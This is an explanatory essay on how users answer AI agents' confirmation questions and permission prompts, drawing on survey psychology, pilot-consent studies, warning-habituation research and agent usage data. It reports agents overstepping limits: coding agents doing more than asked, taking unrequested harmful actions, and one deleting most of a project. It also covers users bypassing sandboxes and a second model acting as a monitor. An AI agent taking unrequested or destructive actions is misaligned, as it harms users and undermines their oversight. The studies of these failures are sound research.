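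A limited search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that compare confirmation, menu and open questions from language-model agents. Recent studies vary other things. Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested clarifying questions with and without images on 73 people. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found higher satisfaction with an assistant that asked clarifying questions than with one that didn't. Any claim that people prefer confirmation questions is therefore an inference from research on related forms. There is reasonably good evidence that people like relevant questions, but the studies that included confirmation questions show no sign that people like them better than menus.

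### What puts people off

In the chatbot study, participants' most direct complaint about confirmation questions was that a chatbot that kept confirming seemed less competent. This somewhat supports Google's and Nuance's warnings that needless confirmation is tedious, although participants were explaining a choice between two scripts, not reacting to an assistant they used every day. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend varying the wording and setting the confidence threshold so that a chatbot doesn't express uncertainty too often.

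Varied wording won't help much if the question is unnecessary. If the manager sent last quarter's report to the same eight people, her agent can find that email and work out who "the team" is. If it asks her instead, she has to do a search that the agent could have done. The search and chatbot studies didn't test this kind of question, but some Bing users skipped the pane when the results already answered them, which is consistent with this point. After checking, the agent can still ask for confirmation, with a better question such as "Same eight people as last quarter?"

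A poor guess does more damage than a poor open question in one respect, because it shows the user exactly what the agent misunderstood. If an agent asks someone planning a trip to Washington "Bellevue in Nebraska?", the user learns that it has the wrong place, which they wouldn't learn from "Which Bellevue?" This may be useful to know after one bad guess, but after several, the user has good reason to think that explaining the job will take longer than doing it themselves.

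Timing probably matters too, but the evidence is thin. In the experiment with good and bad questions, people clicked more on the first question of a session than on later ones. Average satisfaction was 3.04 in sessions where a poor question came before a good one, and 3.28 in sessions where a good one came before a poor one. The difference is small, and one session could count towards both averages. If it is real, an agent should start with the question it thinks is most likely to be worth asking.

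### Preferring to correct a draft

Some people would rather see a result and fix it than answer questions first. Ashktorab and colleagues cite an earlier robot study in which users preferred the robot to ignore its uncertainty and carry on until they corrected it. In their own experiment, people were more tolerant of a chatbot that acted on its best guess when the customer could fix a mistake with one more message. Others called the same behaviour rude and objected that the chatbot had started something the customer hadn't asked for.

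*LikeBench* (2025), a benchmark for how well language models adapt to a user's tastes, includes a profile of a user who dislikes questions and would usually rather have the assistant state its assumptions, except when a request is very ambiguous or the stakes are higher. Another profile describes a user who wants a best-guess answer first and then exactly one question. These profiles are for testing models, so they don't show how many real people have such tastes, but they illustrate why one policy won't suit everyone.

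In the cost model, acting first put little burden on the user when mistakes were quick to fix. A draft also helps people who, like the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study, don't always know what they want until they see an answer. If asked to approve a plan beforehand, they might say yes without supplying the missing details.

The argument is weaker for long tasks, where 81% of Zhou and colleagues' participants preferred intermediate checks to a single check at the end.

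For the sales report, the agent could combine the two approaches by drafting the email, with the PDF attached and the eight addresses filled in, and leaving it unsent. The manager could then check and correct the message itself instead of a description of it.

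## Why people agree to a proposal that is wrong

Suppose the sales manager's agent proposes sending the report to all 45 people on sales-all, and she says yes. She may not have read the proposal, or she may have read it without thinking of the outside contractors. Psychologists have found several reasons why people accept suggestions they would not have made themselves. Most of this research comes from surveys, consumer choices and conversations between people, so applying it to agents takes some judgement. All of these reasons can affect even the first question a user sees, before repeated prompts have dulled her attention.

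### Agreeing whatever the question

Acquiescence is survey researchers' term for the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In a well-known example reported in 1981, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group of Americans whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked another group whether they agreed with the reverse. About 60% agreed with the first statement and 57% with the second. If the two groups were alike, at least 17% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they heard.

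One explanation is that people first look for reasons a statement could be true, and those who want to finish quickly stop there. The question "By 'the team' you mean sales-all?" can lead the manager to do the same. She can easily see why the list might be right, since everyone on her team is on it. But she may not remember that the contractors are on it too unless she also looks for reasons the list might be wrong.

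Acquiescence should matter most when people have no firm view, and many people have none about the causes of crime. The manager knows who should see her report, but she may never have thought about how to arrange the archive folder, so her yes about the folder is less reliable. The evidence comes from surveys, so applying it to agents is an inference.

The product-search study is a little closer to an agent's question, because a program asked the questions. Zou and colleagues found that about 17% of answers were wrong. This share stayed roughly the same throughout a conversation, so fatigue doesn't explain the errors. It varied more between people than between products, and a couple of participants got a large share wrong. But the errors include both wrong yeses and wrong noes, so the figures show that people often answer simple questions incorrectly, not that they tend to say yes.

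### Starting from the agent's number

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. In an experiment from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

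People should ignore a number from a wheel of fortune, but an AI agent's proposal usually contains some information, so moving towards it is partly sensible. The asking price of a house also contains some information. In a 1987 experiment, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale showed estate agents the same house with different asking prices. The estate agents' valuations rose and fell with the asking price, even though valuing houses was their job.

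Anchoring can distort corrections as well as approvals. If the manager's agent says "I'll keep the last three drafts, sound right?", she might reply "Make it five", although she would have said "ten" if it had asked how many to keep. The agent would treat the mistake as corrected, but would still keep too few drafts. The risk applies mainly to quantities such as budgets, dates and durations. It hardly arises with a choice like "PDF or spreadsheet?", which has no intermediate option. These two experiments used a wheel and a price list, so they don't show how strongly an agent's suggestion would anchor its user.

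### The pull of a default

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared uptake of an option when it was the default (opt-out) with uptake when people had to choose it (opt-in). Making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In the 38 datasets where people made an either/or choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

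Results varied widely around this average. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 datasets, had no clear effect in ten, and backfired in two. Jachimowicz and colleagues could explain little of this variation. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that accounting for the subject, the study design and the proposed mechanisms reduced it by only 6.7%.

The average may also be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. One of their tests suggested that eight studies were missing, but adding them would have raised the average to 0.80. They advise caution, since such tests can mislead when results vary this much.

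Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reached a much less favourable conclusion about nudges, the wider group of techniques that steer people by changing how a choice is presented. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, they reanalysed a large collection of nudge studies with an average effect of 0.43. After they corrected for publication bias, the average fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 if they used only the most precise estimate from each study. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12 or 0.23. The ranges around these two corrected averages ran from zero to above 0.4, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence for this category undecided. The category also includes other techniques, so neither average is an estimate for defaults alone.

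A second critique, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), put the corrected average for all nudges at about zero. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post on the research methods blog Replication Index, objects that both critiques report an average and neglect the spread around it. The statistical models assume that true effects are spread symmetrically. Under that assumption, a shortage of negative results implies that researchers left many unpublished, but perhaps most nudges have small positive effects and a few have large ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The post also calculates that the positive effects alone average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. These figures are weaker support than they look, because an average of only the positive effects must be positive, even if nudges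 do as much harm as good.

Some defaults probably influence people strongly, but nobody can predict very well which ones. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average effect of 0.58 for defaults, with an uncertainty range of 0.17 to 1.00, based on only 14 observations.

With a confirmation question, nothing happens until the user answers, so it isn't strictly a default. Jachimowicz and colleagues left out comparisons between a default and a forced choice, which would have been more relevant here. A stated assumption is a true default, because the agent goes ahead unless the user objects. A confirmation question also becomes a default if the software treats an empty reply as a yes.

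Confirmation questions resemble defaults in some ways. Defaults had more effect when people saw them as the designer's recommendation, and "I'll email the PDF to these eight people" sounds like a recommendation too. Accepting a default or a proposal is also less work than changing it. But the studies in these meta-analyses concern choices such as pensions, organ donation and food, so they don't measure how much an agent's proposal sways its user.

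### The awkwardness of saying no

Contradicting someone can seem rude or imply that they were careless. A new employee whose boss says "You've done this before, right?" may say yes just to avoid contradicting the boss.

It is less clear whether people mind contradicting a program. In experiments that Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney published in 1999, people used a computer and then rated its performance. They rated it more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if to be polite. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the work with desktop computers and reported in 2023 that she did not find the effect. She suggested that people may treat a technology socially only while it is new. An agent that chats in a friendly way is newer and more like a person than a desktop computer, so neither result settles how people treat agents.

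For an agent's user, the extra work of explaining what is wrong is probably a larger cost than any awkwardness.

### Less checking after a question

Zheng and colleagues ran the most direct experiment with an AI assistant, testing whether clarifying questions change how carefully people check what the assistant then recommends. They recruited 180 people online and gave each of them three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a trip to New York, renting a flat, buying a car and arranging a group dinner.

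Each decision had three parts, each with a firm requirement and an open preference. In one part of the smart lock decision, the lock had to be installed within a week, and the preference was whether to install it yourself or have someone else do it. Half of the participants immediately got a recommendation of about 200 words. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, so one of the three parts had no question. The assistant then followed their answers.

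Each participant received three recommendations, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, a participant who chose to install the lock might be recommended a suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the fault by comparing them with the recommendation. They then either accepted the recommendation unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request.

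| | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds | Yes |
| Time spent on the evaluation page | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds | Yes |
| Opened at least one source | 46% | 37% | No |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, correct ones | 61% | 76% | Yes |
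| Accepted unchanged, faulty ones | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Left the faulty paragraph as it was | 57% | 66% | No |
| Named the fault in a written request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Said later that they had noticed the fault | 50% | 40% | No |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |

People who answered questions were more willing to accept both correct recommendations (by 15 percentage points) and faulty ones (by 13 points), so they were about as good as the others at telling the two apart. They also felt that the assistant understood their requirements and preferences better (5.4 compared with 4.9) and felt less need to double-check (5.1 compared with 5.7). General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly.

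Some of this extra acceptance was probably justified. Without questions, the assistant picked a preference at random, so people had more reason to ask for changes unrelated to the fault. When the assistant asked questions, requests based on personal preference fell from 19% of recommendations to 11%. A person who objects to a faulty recommendation because she dislikes the lock hasn't caught the fault, but her objection still lowers the acceptance rate. The 13-point rise is therefore a poor measure of how many more faults people missed. The three non-significant rows about the faulty paragraph and the fault itself are the fairest measures. All three show less careful checking, with differences of 8 to 10 points, but these could be due to chance.

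The comparison within the group that answered questions is more convincing. These people accepted 60% of recommendations when the fault lay in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it lay elsewhere. They named the fault in 23% of the first kind and 37% of the second. Both differences were significant. The share who later said they had noticed the fault also differed (37% and 43%), but not significantly. People who were asked no questions accepted 39% of faulty recommendations, which is close to the 43% accepted when the fault lay outside the questions, so most of the extra acceptance came from the subjects that the questions had covered.

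Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations, which the experiment can't separate. People may treat a subject as settled once the assistant has asked about it and used their answer. Or they may see that a paragraph reflects their choice, think it looks like a good fit, and skim the rest of it. Faster reading alone wouldn't explain why they missed faults in those paragraphs in particular, though they may also have read faster because they had already thought about the options.

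This experiment is only indirect evidence about confirmation questions, because it used menu questions with two options each, and people judged the recommendation that followed, not the question. It did not measure how often people say yes to "I'll order the lock that arrives in two weeks, sound right?" It does suggest that if the manager confirms that "the team" means the sales group, she may check the recipients of the finished email less carefully, even if the agent has added somebody else.

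The participants also had little at stake. They weren't going to buy the lock, the researchers had invented the requirements, and the bonus for careful answers was £0.20. People spending their own money might check more. But a broken requirement is easy to notice when the requirement is printed on the same screen, and other faults may be harder to spot. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a factual error, which participants could have caught by opening a source.

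### Pilots who had to give consent

More than 25 years ago, aviation researchers studied "management by consent", which is closer to a confirmation question. An aircraft's automated systems propose an action and can't carry it out until the pilot agrees. Under "management by exception", they can start an action on their own, and the pilot steps in if something is wrong.

In *Automation management strategies*, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter asked 206 airline pilots whether they preferred management by consent, where automation acts only if the pilot approves, or management by exception, where it acts unless the pilot objects. The pilots strongly preferred consent, mainly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. They had good reason to want a say, since automation had surprised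 78.2% of them at some point.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well consent works. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made them refuse or intervene. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so agreed to actions they should have stopped.

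*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines the two kinds of conflict that pilots faced. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong because it breaks another rule or is impossible to follow, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction may be fine, but the automation does more than the pilot expects, does less, or carries it out in an undesirable way. Pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss those where the automation did more than they expected.

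The researchers blame poor feedback from the systems, and pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do, for pilots missing its unexpected actions. According to Olson's *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001), pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments. They look at particular indications to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect. This works reasonably well for noticing that an expected action didn't happen, but badly for noticing an action they didn't expect. For example, when a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the descent. Pilots don't expect this, so they often don't check for it.

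A user can check an agent's proposal in the same way. If the agent writes "I'll archive the 14 old drafts, remove shared access to the folder and email the PDF to the sales group", the manager may look for the drafts, the PDF and the sales group, find all three and say yes. She never asked about shared access, so she doesn't think to check for it. Coding agents tend to do more than users asked, so this kind of mistake may be common in their proposals too.

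People can miss an error even when the relevant information is in front of them. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. In another simulator study, a system automatically loaded instructions from air traffic control into the flight computer. Pilots using it were less likely to notice that an order to "descend" gave a higher altitude. When the aircraft climbed, some tried to fix the autopilot, which was working correctly. Entering the altitude themselves would presumably have made them think about it, much as an open question makes a user think about the answer.

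Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, also reports that pilots missed more conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control and when they had low trust in the automation. The first finding makes sense because a pilot has little reason to question a controller who is nearly always right. The finding about automation is surprising, because distrust should make people check more. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation used it less and knew less about its behaviour, but that is a guess.

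These publications appear to come from one line of research and may share participants, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations. The systems were also much simpler than an AI agent and couldn't explain in words what they were about to do. Even so, the participants were trained professionals who wanted the right to consent, and they often failed to notice when they should refuse.

### When a yes is reasonable

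Saying yes without checking can be reasonable. The manager may not care whether the agent sends a PDF or a spreadsheet, or she may trust the agent because it has done the job correctly every Friday for a year.

The earlier cost model, with its invented numbers, shows when trusting the agent is justified. Suppose a careful check takes 20 seconds longer than a glance and would catch any mistake. A missed mistake loses the user 600 seconds and correcting a caught one takes 30, so catching it saves 570. If the agent is right 99% of the time, checking saves an average of 5.7 seconds, less than the 20 it takes. If the agent is right 80% of the time, checking saves 114 seconds. The break-even point is an accuracy of about 96.5%, which rises to about 99.7% when a missed mistake loses 6,000 seconds. The same user can therefore be justified in approving the archiving at a glance even if the email needs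 a careful check.

An approval rate doesn't show whether users are checking the agent's proposals. If users approve 95% of them, they may be careful people whose agent is right 95% of the time, or careless people whose agent is right far less often. To tell the difference, researchers have to include some proposals they know are wrong, as Zheng and colleagues and the pilot studies did. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people accepted correct recommendations more often than faulty ones whether or not they had answered questions, so they weren't agreeing blindly.

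People who accept a paragraph with a planted fault may have noticed the fault and decided that it didn't matter. Zheng and colleagues therefore explained each fault at the end and asked people whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed it had left the paragraph unchanged in 24% of cases, compared with 92% for those who hadn't noticed and 90% for those who had only suspected that something was wrong. These figures imply that people had recognised the fault in only about 18% of the faulty paragraphs they accepted, so they mostly accepted faults because they hadn't found them.

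That estimate relies on people's memories, and some may have said they had noticed a fault when they only recognised it after someone pointed it out. If so, the true share of informed acceptance is below 18%. The 90% figure is also striking, because these people had some doubt but nearly always let the paragraph stand.

Another way to test whether people want what they accept is to give them more time. If a user says yes because the proposal suits her, more time shouldn't change her answer much. In four experiments and four pilot studies, *The Limits of Defaults* found that defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had longer, which suggests that much of the agreement came from haste. But *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people's susceptibility to nudges depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they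 decide automatically or deliberately. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, although time pressure is only one way to make people less deliberate. Neither paper is about AI agents.

Review time alone is weak evidence that someone checked a proposal. A manager who knows the eight people in the sales group can check a list of their names in two seconds, while someone who looks at it for a minute may be thinking about something else. A better test is whether the person would have rejected a wrong list.

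If the manager says yes purely because she trusts the agent, her answer may be reasonable, but it shouldn't make the agent more confident that its list of recipients is right. In that case she would have approved any list, so her yes is based on the agent's past accuracy and gives no new information about who "the team" is this time.

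## What repeated approval requests do to attention

A sales manager who reads the first question her agent asks may approve the fiftieth without reading it. The factors that can make people agree to a wrong proposal the first time, such as a tendency to agree whatever the question, still apply later. Repetition adds habituation, a decline in attention to a prompt as people see it repeatedly. Habituation is one of the simplest forms of learning and occurs in insects and fish as well as people. It is usually useful because it lets an animal ignore things that don't matter.

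People also stop checking because they are tired of making decisions or have come to trust the agent. Those are at least partly choices, while habituation is automatic. But the agent receives the same yes in every case, so the causes are hard to tell apart.

### Habituation to security warnings

The most detailed measurements come from roughly decade-old research on computer security warnings. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and kept falling after that.

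Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), extended this to a working week. Each of the fifteen participants lay in a scanner at the same time every day and looked at pictures of warnings and ordinary software for three seconds each, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each warning appeared four times a day. Attention to the warnings fell over the week and recovered only partly overnight. They conclude that habituation is an automatic brain response, not wilful carelessness.

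The decline in eye movements was fairly modest. People's eyes came to rest 9.1 times per picture on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth, so they were still looking at the pictures. They were also rating the pictures in a scanner, with no decision to make.

In a field experiment reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues had 102 students install and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told participants to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and quizzed them to make sure they knew which four.

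At the start, participants rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, this had fallen to 55% among those who always saw the same warning design and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Some of the decline may have occurred because participants who installed a dangerous app found that nothing bad happened. But that was equally true of both groups, so the 21-point difference between them must come from the warnings' appearance.

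The unchanging warnings kept the same design but listed different permissions for each app, much as an agent's prompts look alike while proposing different actions. Participants saw fewer than five warnings a day, while a coding agent can ask for dozens or hundreds of approvals.

Vance and colleagues also review earlier experiments. In one, people saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its content changed. In a follow-up, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. In another, people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different.

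The last result matters for confirmation questions. An agent that asks only when in doubt should ask far less often than software that requests permission for every command, so users should habituate to its questions more slowly. But if the agent's questions and routine permission requests appear in the same kind of box, a user might carry the habit of saying yes from the requests to the questions. None of these experiments tested this carryover with an agent.

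### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The largest body of data on agents comes from Anthropic, which reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an apparently earlier Anthropic article, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If the two figures are comparable, the share of prompts that users reject fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have proposed fewer commands worth rejecting.

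Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid professional testers to find out what users miss. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

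Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this drop, but Anthropic doesn't say how the study chose when to show the dangerous commands. Testers who clicked quickly would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the people tested late may have been less careful from the start.

Repetition can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some presumably didn't read the prompt, and others may have read it without understanding what the command would do. A manager who reads a list of eight colleagues does understand what it says.

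These detection rates are far below the roughly 75% of wrong guesses that users had to catch in the earlier cost model for a confirmation question to beat an open one. If users caught only 5%, confirming was barely better than not asking at all. But the model covered misunderstood requests, and nobody knows whether people catch those more or less often than dangerous commands.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. People working on their own projects might check more carefully, although many of them have clicked through far more prompts than any tester did.

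Anthropic also had a product to promote, since it published the study to explain why it was making "auto mode" the default for most Claude Code subscribers. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, including 137 of the 143 that testers stopped.

Its analysis of real sessions supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

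In the article that gave the 93% figure, Anthropic also reports that auto mode missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. It concedes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The tester study suggests that few people review that carefully, at least when the code isn't theirs.

### Why an approval rate proves so little

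The 97% approval rate can't show that many users approve prompts reflexively, although Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do and may be right. If an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, and the user approves every correct one, a 97% approval rate means the user also approved 20 of the wrong proposals and rejected the other 30.

| Share of wrong proposals the user catches | Wrong proposals caught | Wrong proposals approved | Approval rate |
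| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 97.5% |
| 13.6% | 7 | 43 | 99.3% |
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 100% |

If an agent is wrong about 5% of the time, a perfect checker's approval rate is only about four percentage points lower than that of someone who misses 43 mistakes out of 50. If the agent were wrong 1% of the time, the perfect checker would approve 99% of its proposals, and an observer who saw only that number might think the checker never read them.

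If *w* is the share of proposals that are wrong and *d* is the share of those that users catch, the approval rate is 1 − *wd*. An approval rate of 97% means that *wd* is 3%. That could mean 3% of proposals are wrong and users catch them all, or 6% are wrong and users catch half. If users caught only 13.6%, about 22% of proposals would have to be wrong. The formula holds only if users never reject a correct proposal. A user who rejected every 33rd proposal without reading any of them would also have an approval rate of about 97%.

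### Commands and plans

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they seem to pay attention to plans. Confirmation questions are more like plans than like commands, and it would be encouraging if they got as much attention.

One explanation for the gap is that people read the plan, which comes once at the start of a job and is in ordinary language, but skim the commands, which come by the dozen in a notation that many people find hard to read.

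But plans may also be wrong more often, because each contains many choices the user may dislike and people probably ask for plans mainly when a job is difficult. Some users who reject a plan presumably just want something added.

By the formula, if people reject only plans they want to change, a 39% rejection rate means that at least 39% of plans needed changing and that users caught at least 39% of those plans. If they had caught only 13.6%, as the testers did with dangerous commands, they would have rejected at most 13.6% of plans, even if every plan had needed changing.

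People therefore seem to review plans more carefully than the testers reviewed commands, but they may still miss the mistakes that matter. A user can reject a plan because it leaves out a feature she wants and overlook a step that deletes a folder. The 39% figure could mean that half of all plans were unsatisfactory and users caught 78% of them, or that 78% were unsatisfactory and users caught half.

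### What to measure instead

Researchers can measure how often people catch wrong proposals by planting some, as Anthropic's study did. They also need to measure how often people reject correct ones, because someone who rejects every proposal would catch all the wrong ones without getting any work done. To isolate the effect of repetition, they should place the wrong proposals at random points in a session, so that careful and careless people are equally likely to see them early or late.

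*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both kinds of error. 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and a third set a rule in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

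People who set rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved every action (10.9 compared with 18), but the share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. Their rules mostly put off the decision, since 114 of the 140 were set to "ask". In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, 133 of them because the person approved them when asked. All three groups completed most of the actions the task required.

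Fewer prompts did not lead to better answers in this comparison. But 18 prompts may be too few for habituation to matter much. Yan also compared the three designs as wholes, so other differences between them could explain the result.

Yan's numbers imply that people who approved each action blocked roughly 60% of the unrequested ones, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. Yan's participants judged everyday actions described in plain language, and seven of the 18 actions were out of bounds, which gave participants more reason to stay alert. The detection rate for one kind of prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another, and the rate for confirmation questions would have to be measured directly.

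*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) also measures unsafe approvals, how well people understood the action, and how long they took to decide. These measures help distinguish a user who decides quickly because the proposal is clear from one who hasn't read it.

### What developers say about their own habits

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57% said they wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code.

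Misunderstandings seemed to bother developers more than dangerous commands did. When asked why they interrupt an agent, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who gave the first reason were more likely to want the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous (66% compared with 40%).

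Many people who say they review an agent's code carefully still often approve its actions without close review. Wu and colleagues asked respondents how often they did this for each of seven types of action, such as reading secret files or connecting to outside services. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other respondents was 67%, which is not significantly different.

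This threshold is easy to reach because one of seven types is enough. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without studying it can also be sensible, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit, not a mistake. But 21% of developers often approved requests without studying them even when the agent asked to read secrets or other sensitive files.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether people heard about the problems before they began approving actions this way, and people who delegate a lot may hear about more incidents.

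A developer can want an agent to ask about unclear instructions and still approve its requests for internet access with little scrutiny, since the first concerns what the developer wants and the second concerns authorisation. The survey didn't measure how carefully developers read questions about their intentions. Wu and colleagues also hypothesise, but don't test, that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows.

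For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. 34% also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

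In the survey, 77% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If people really do this, habituation to routine prompts would matter less, because they would still notice the dangerous ones. Yet most testers in Anthropic's study approved planted commands that were clearly dangerous. Although the testers were different people in a different setting, this result is a reason to treat the self-reports with caution.

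*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes 16 agent users. Only three said they read approval prompts carefully, and thirteen said they used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

### Why people switch to automatic approval

People who are tired of prompts can turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. As of June 2026, about half of users of the command-line version had also written their own rules letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program in practice allows almost everything.

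*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) classified the causes of agents misusing files in 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. The user's review of the agent's actions was a factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, often with a setting known as "YOLO mode", and in 31 the approval prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide. Some reports involved both.

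The researchers describe two reasons for switching to automatic approval. Without it, users can face hundreds of prompts in a session, and reading a prompt often doesn't help. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace a single word in a file, and the approval prompt showed a long shell script with error checks and a search command. Even short commands can be hard to assess. Approving "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever is in that file, which the prompt doesn't show.

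Protection that blocks legitimate work has a similar effect. Some agents run commands in a sandbox that limits which files they can reach. When a command fails there, they ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that these repeated requests lead people to disable the sandbox. In another case, a user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

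These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, since people rarely post about sessions where nothing went wrong. They also can't show that prompts would have prevented the damage, because a user who approves every request by hand is no safer than one who automates approval.

Fatigue may not be the only reason users switch to automatic approval. New users fully auto-approve about 20% of Claude Code sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on Anthropic's usage data. Wu and colleagues point out that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some may be watching the work as it happens instead of approving it in advance. That works only for mistakes they can see and stop in time, which rules out an email to 45 people.

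A user can also switch to automatic approval almost by accident. The Codex prompt for the one-word edit included the option "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i" (sed -i is a command that changes files directly). A user who picks it to get past one harmless edit also approves later edits made with the same command, including ones she would have refused.

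## How to word and place the question so that a yes carries information

A yes gives an agent information only if the user would have answered differently if the proposal were wrong. The agent's designers decide what she has to read, how easily she can object, and whether her silence counts as agreement, though the agent can't make her careful.

### Rewriting a weak question

The rewrite below is an illustration, and nobody has tested these wordings. Suppose the sales manager's agent has misread her request twice. It plans to delete the 14 old drafts, which she wants to keep, and to send the report to sales-all, when she means the sales group. It asks:

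> "I'll tidy the sales folder and send the report, sound right?"

This only repeats her own request, so she will say yes whatever the agent is planning. The first repair is to name the details the agent had to guess:

> "I'll delete the 14 old drafts and email the Q3 PDF to sales-all. Sound right?"

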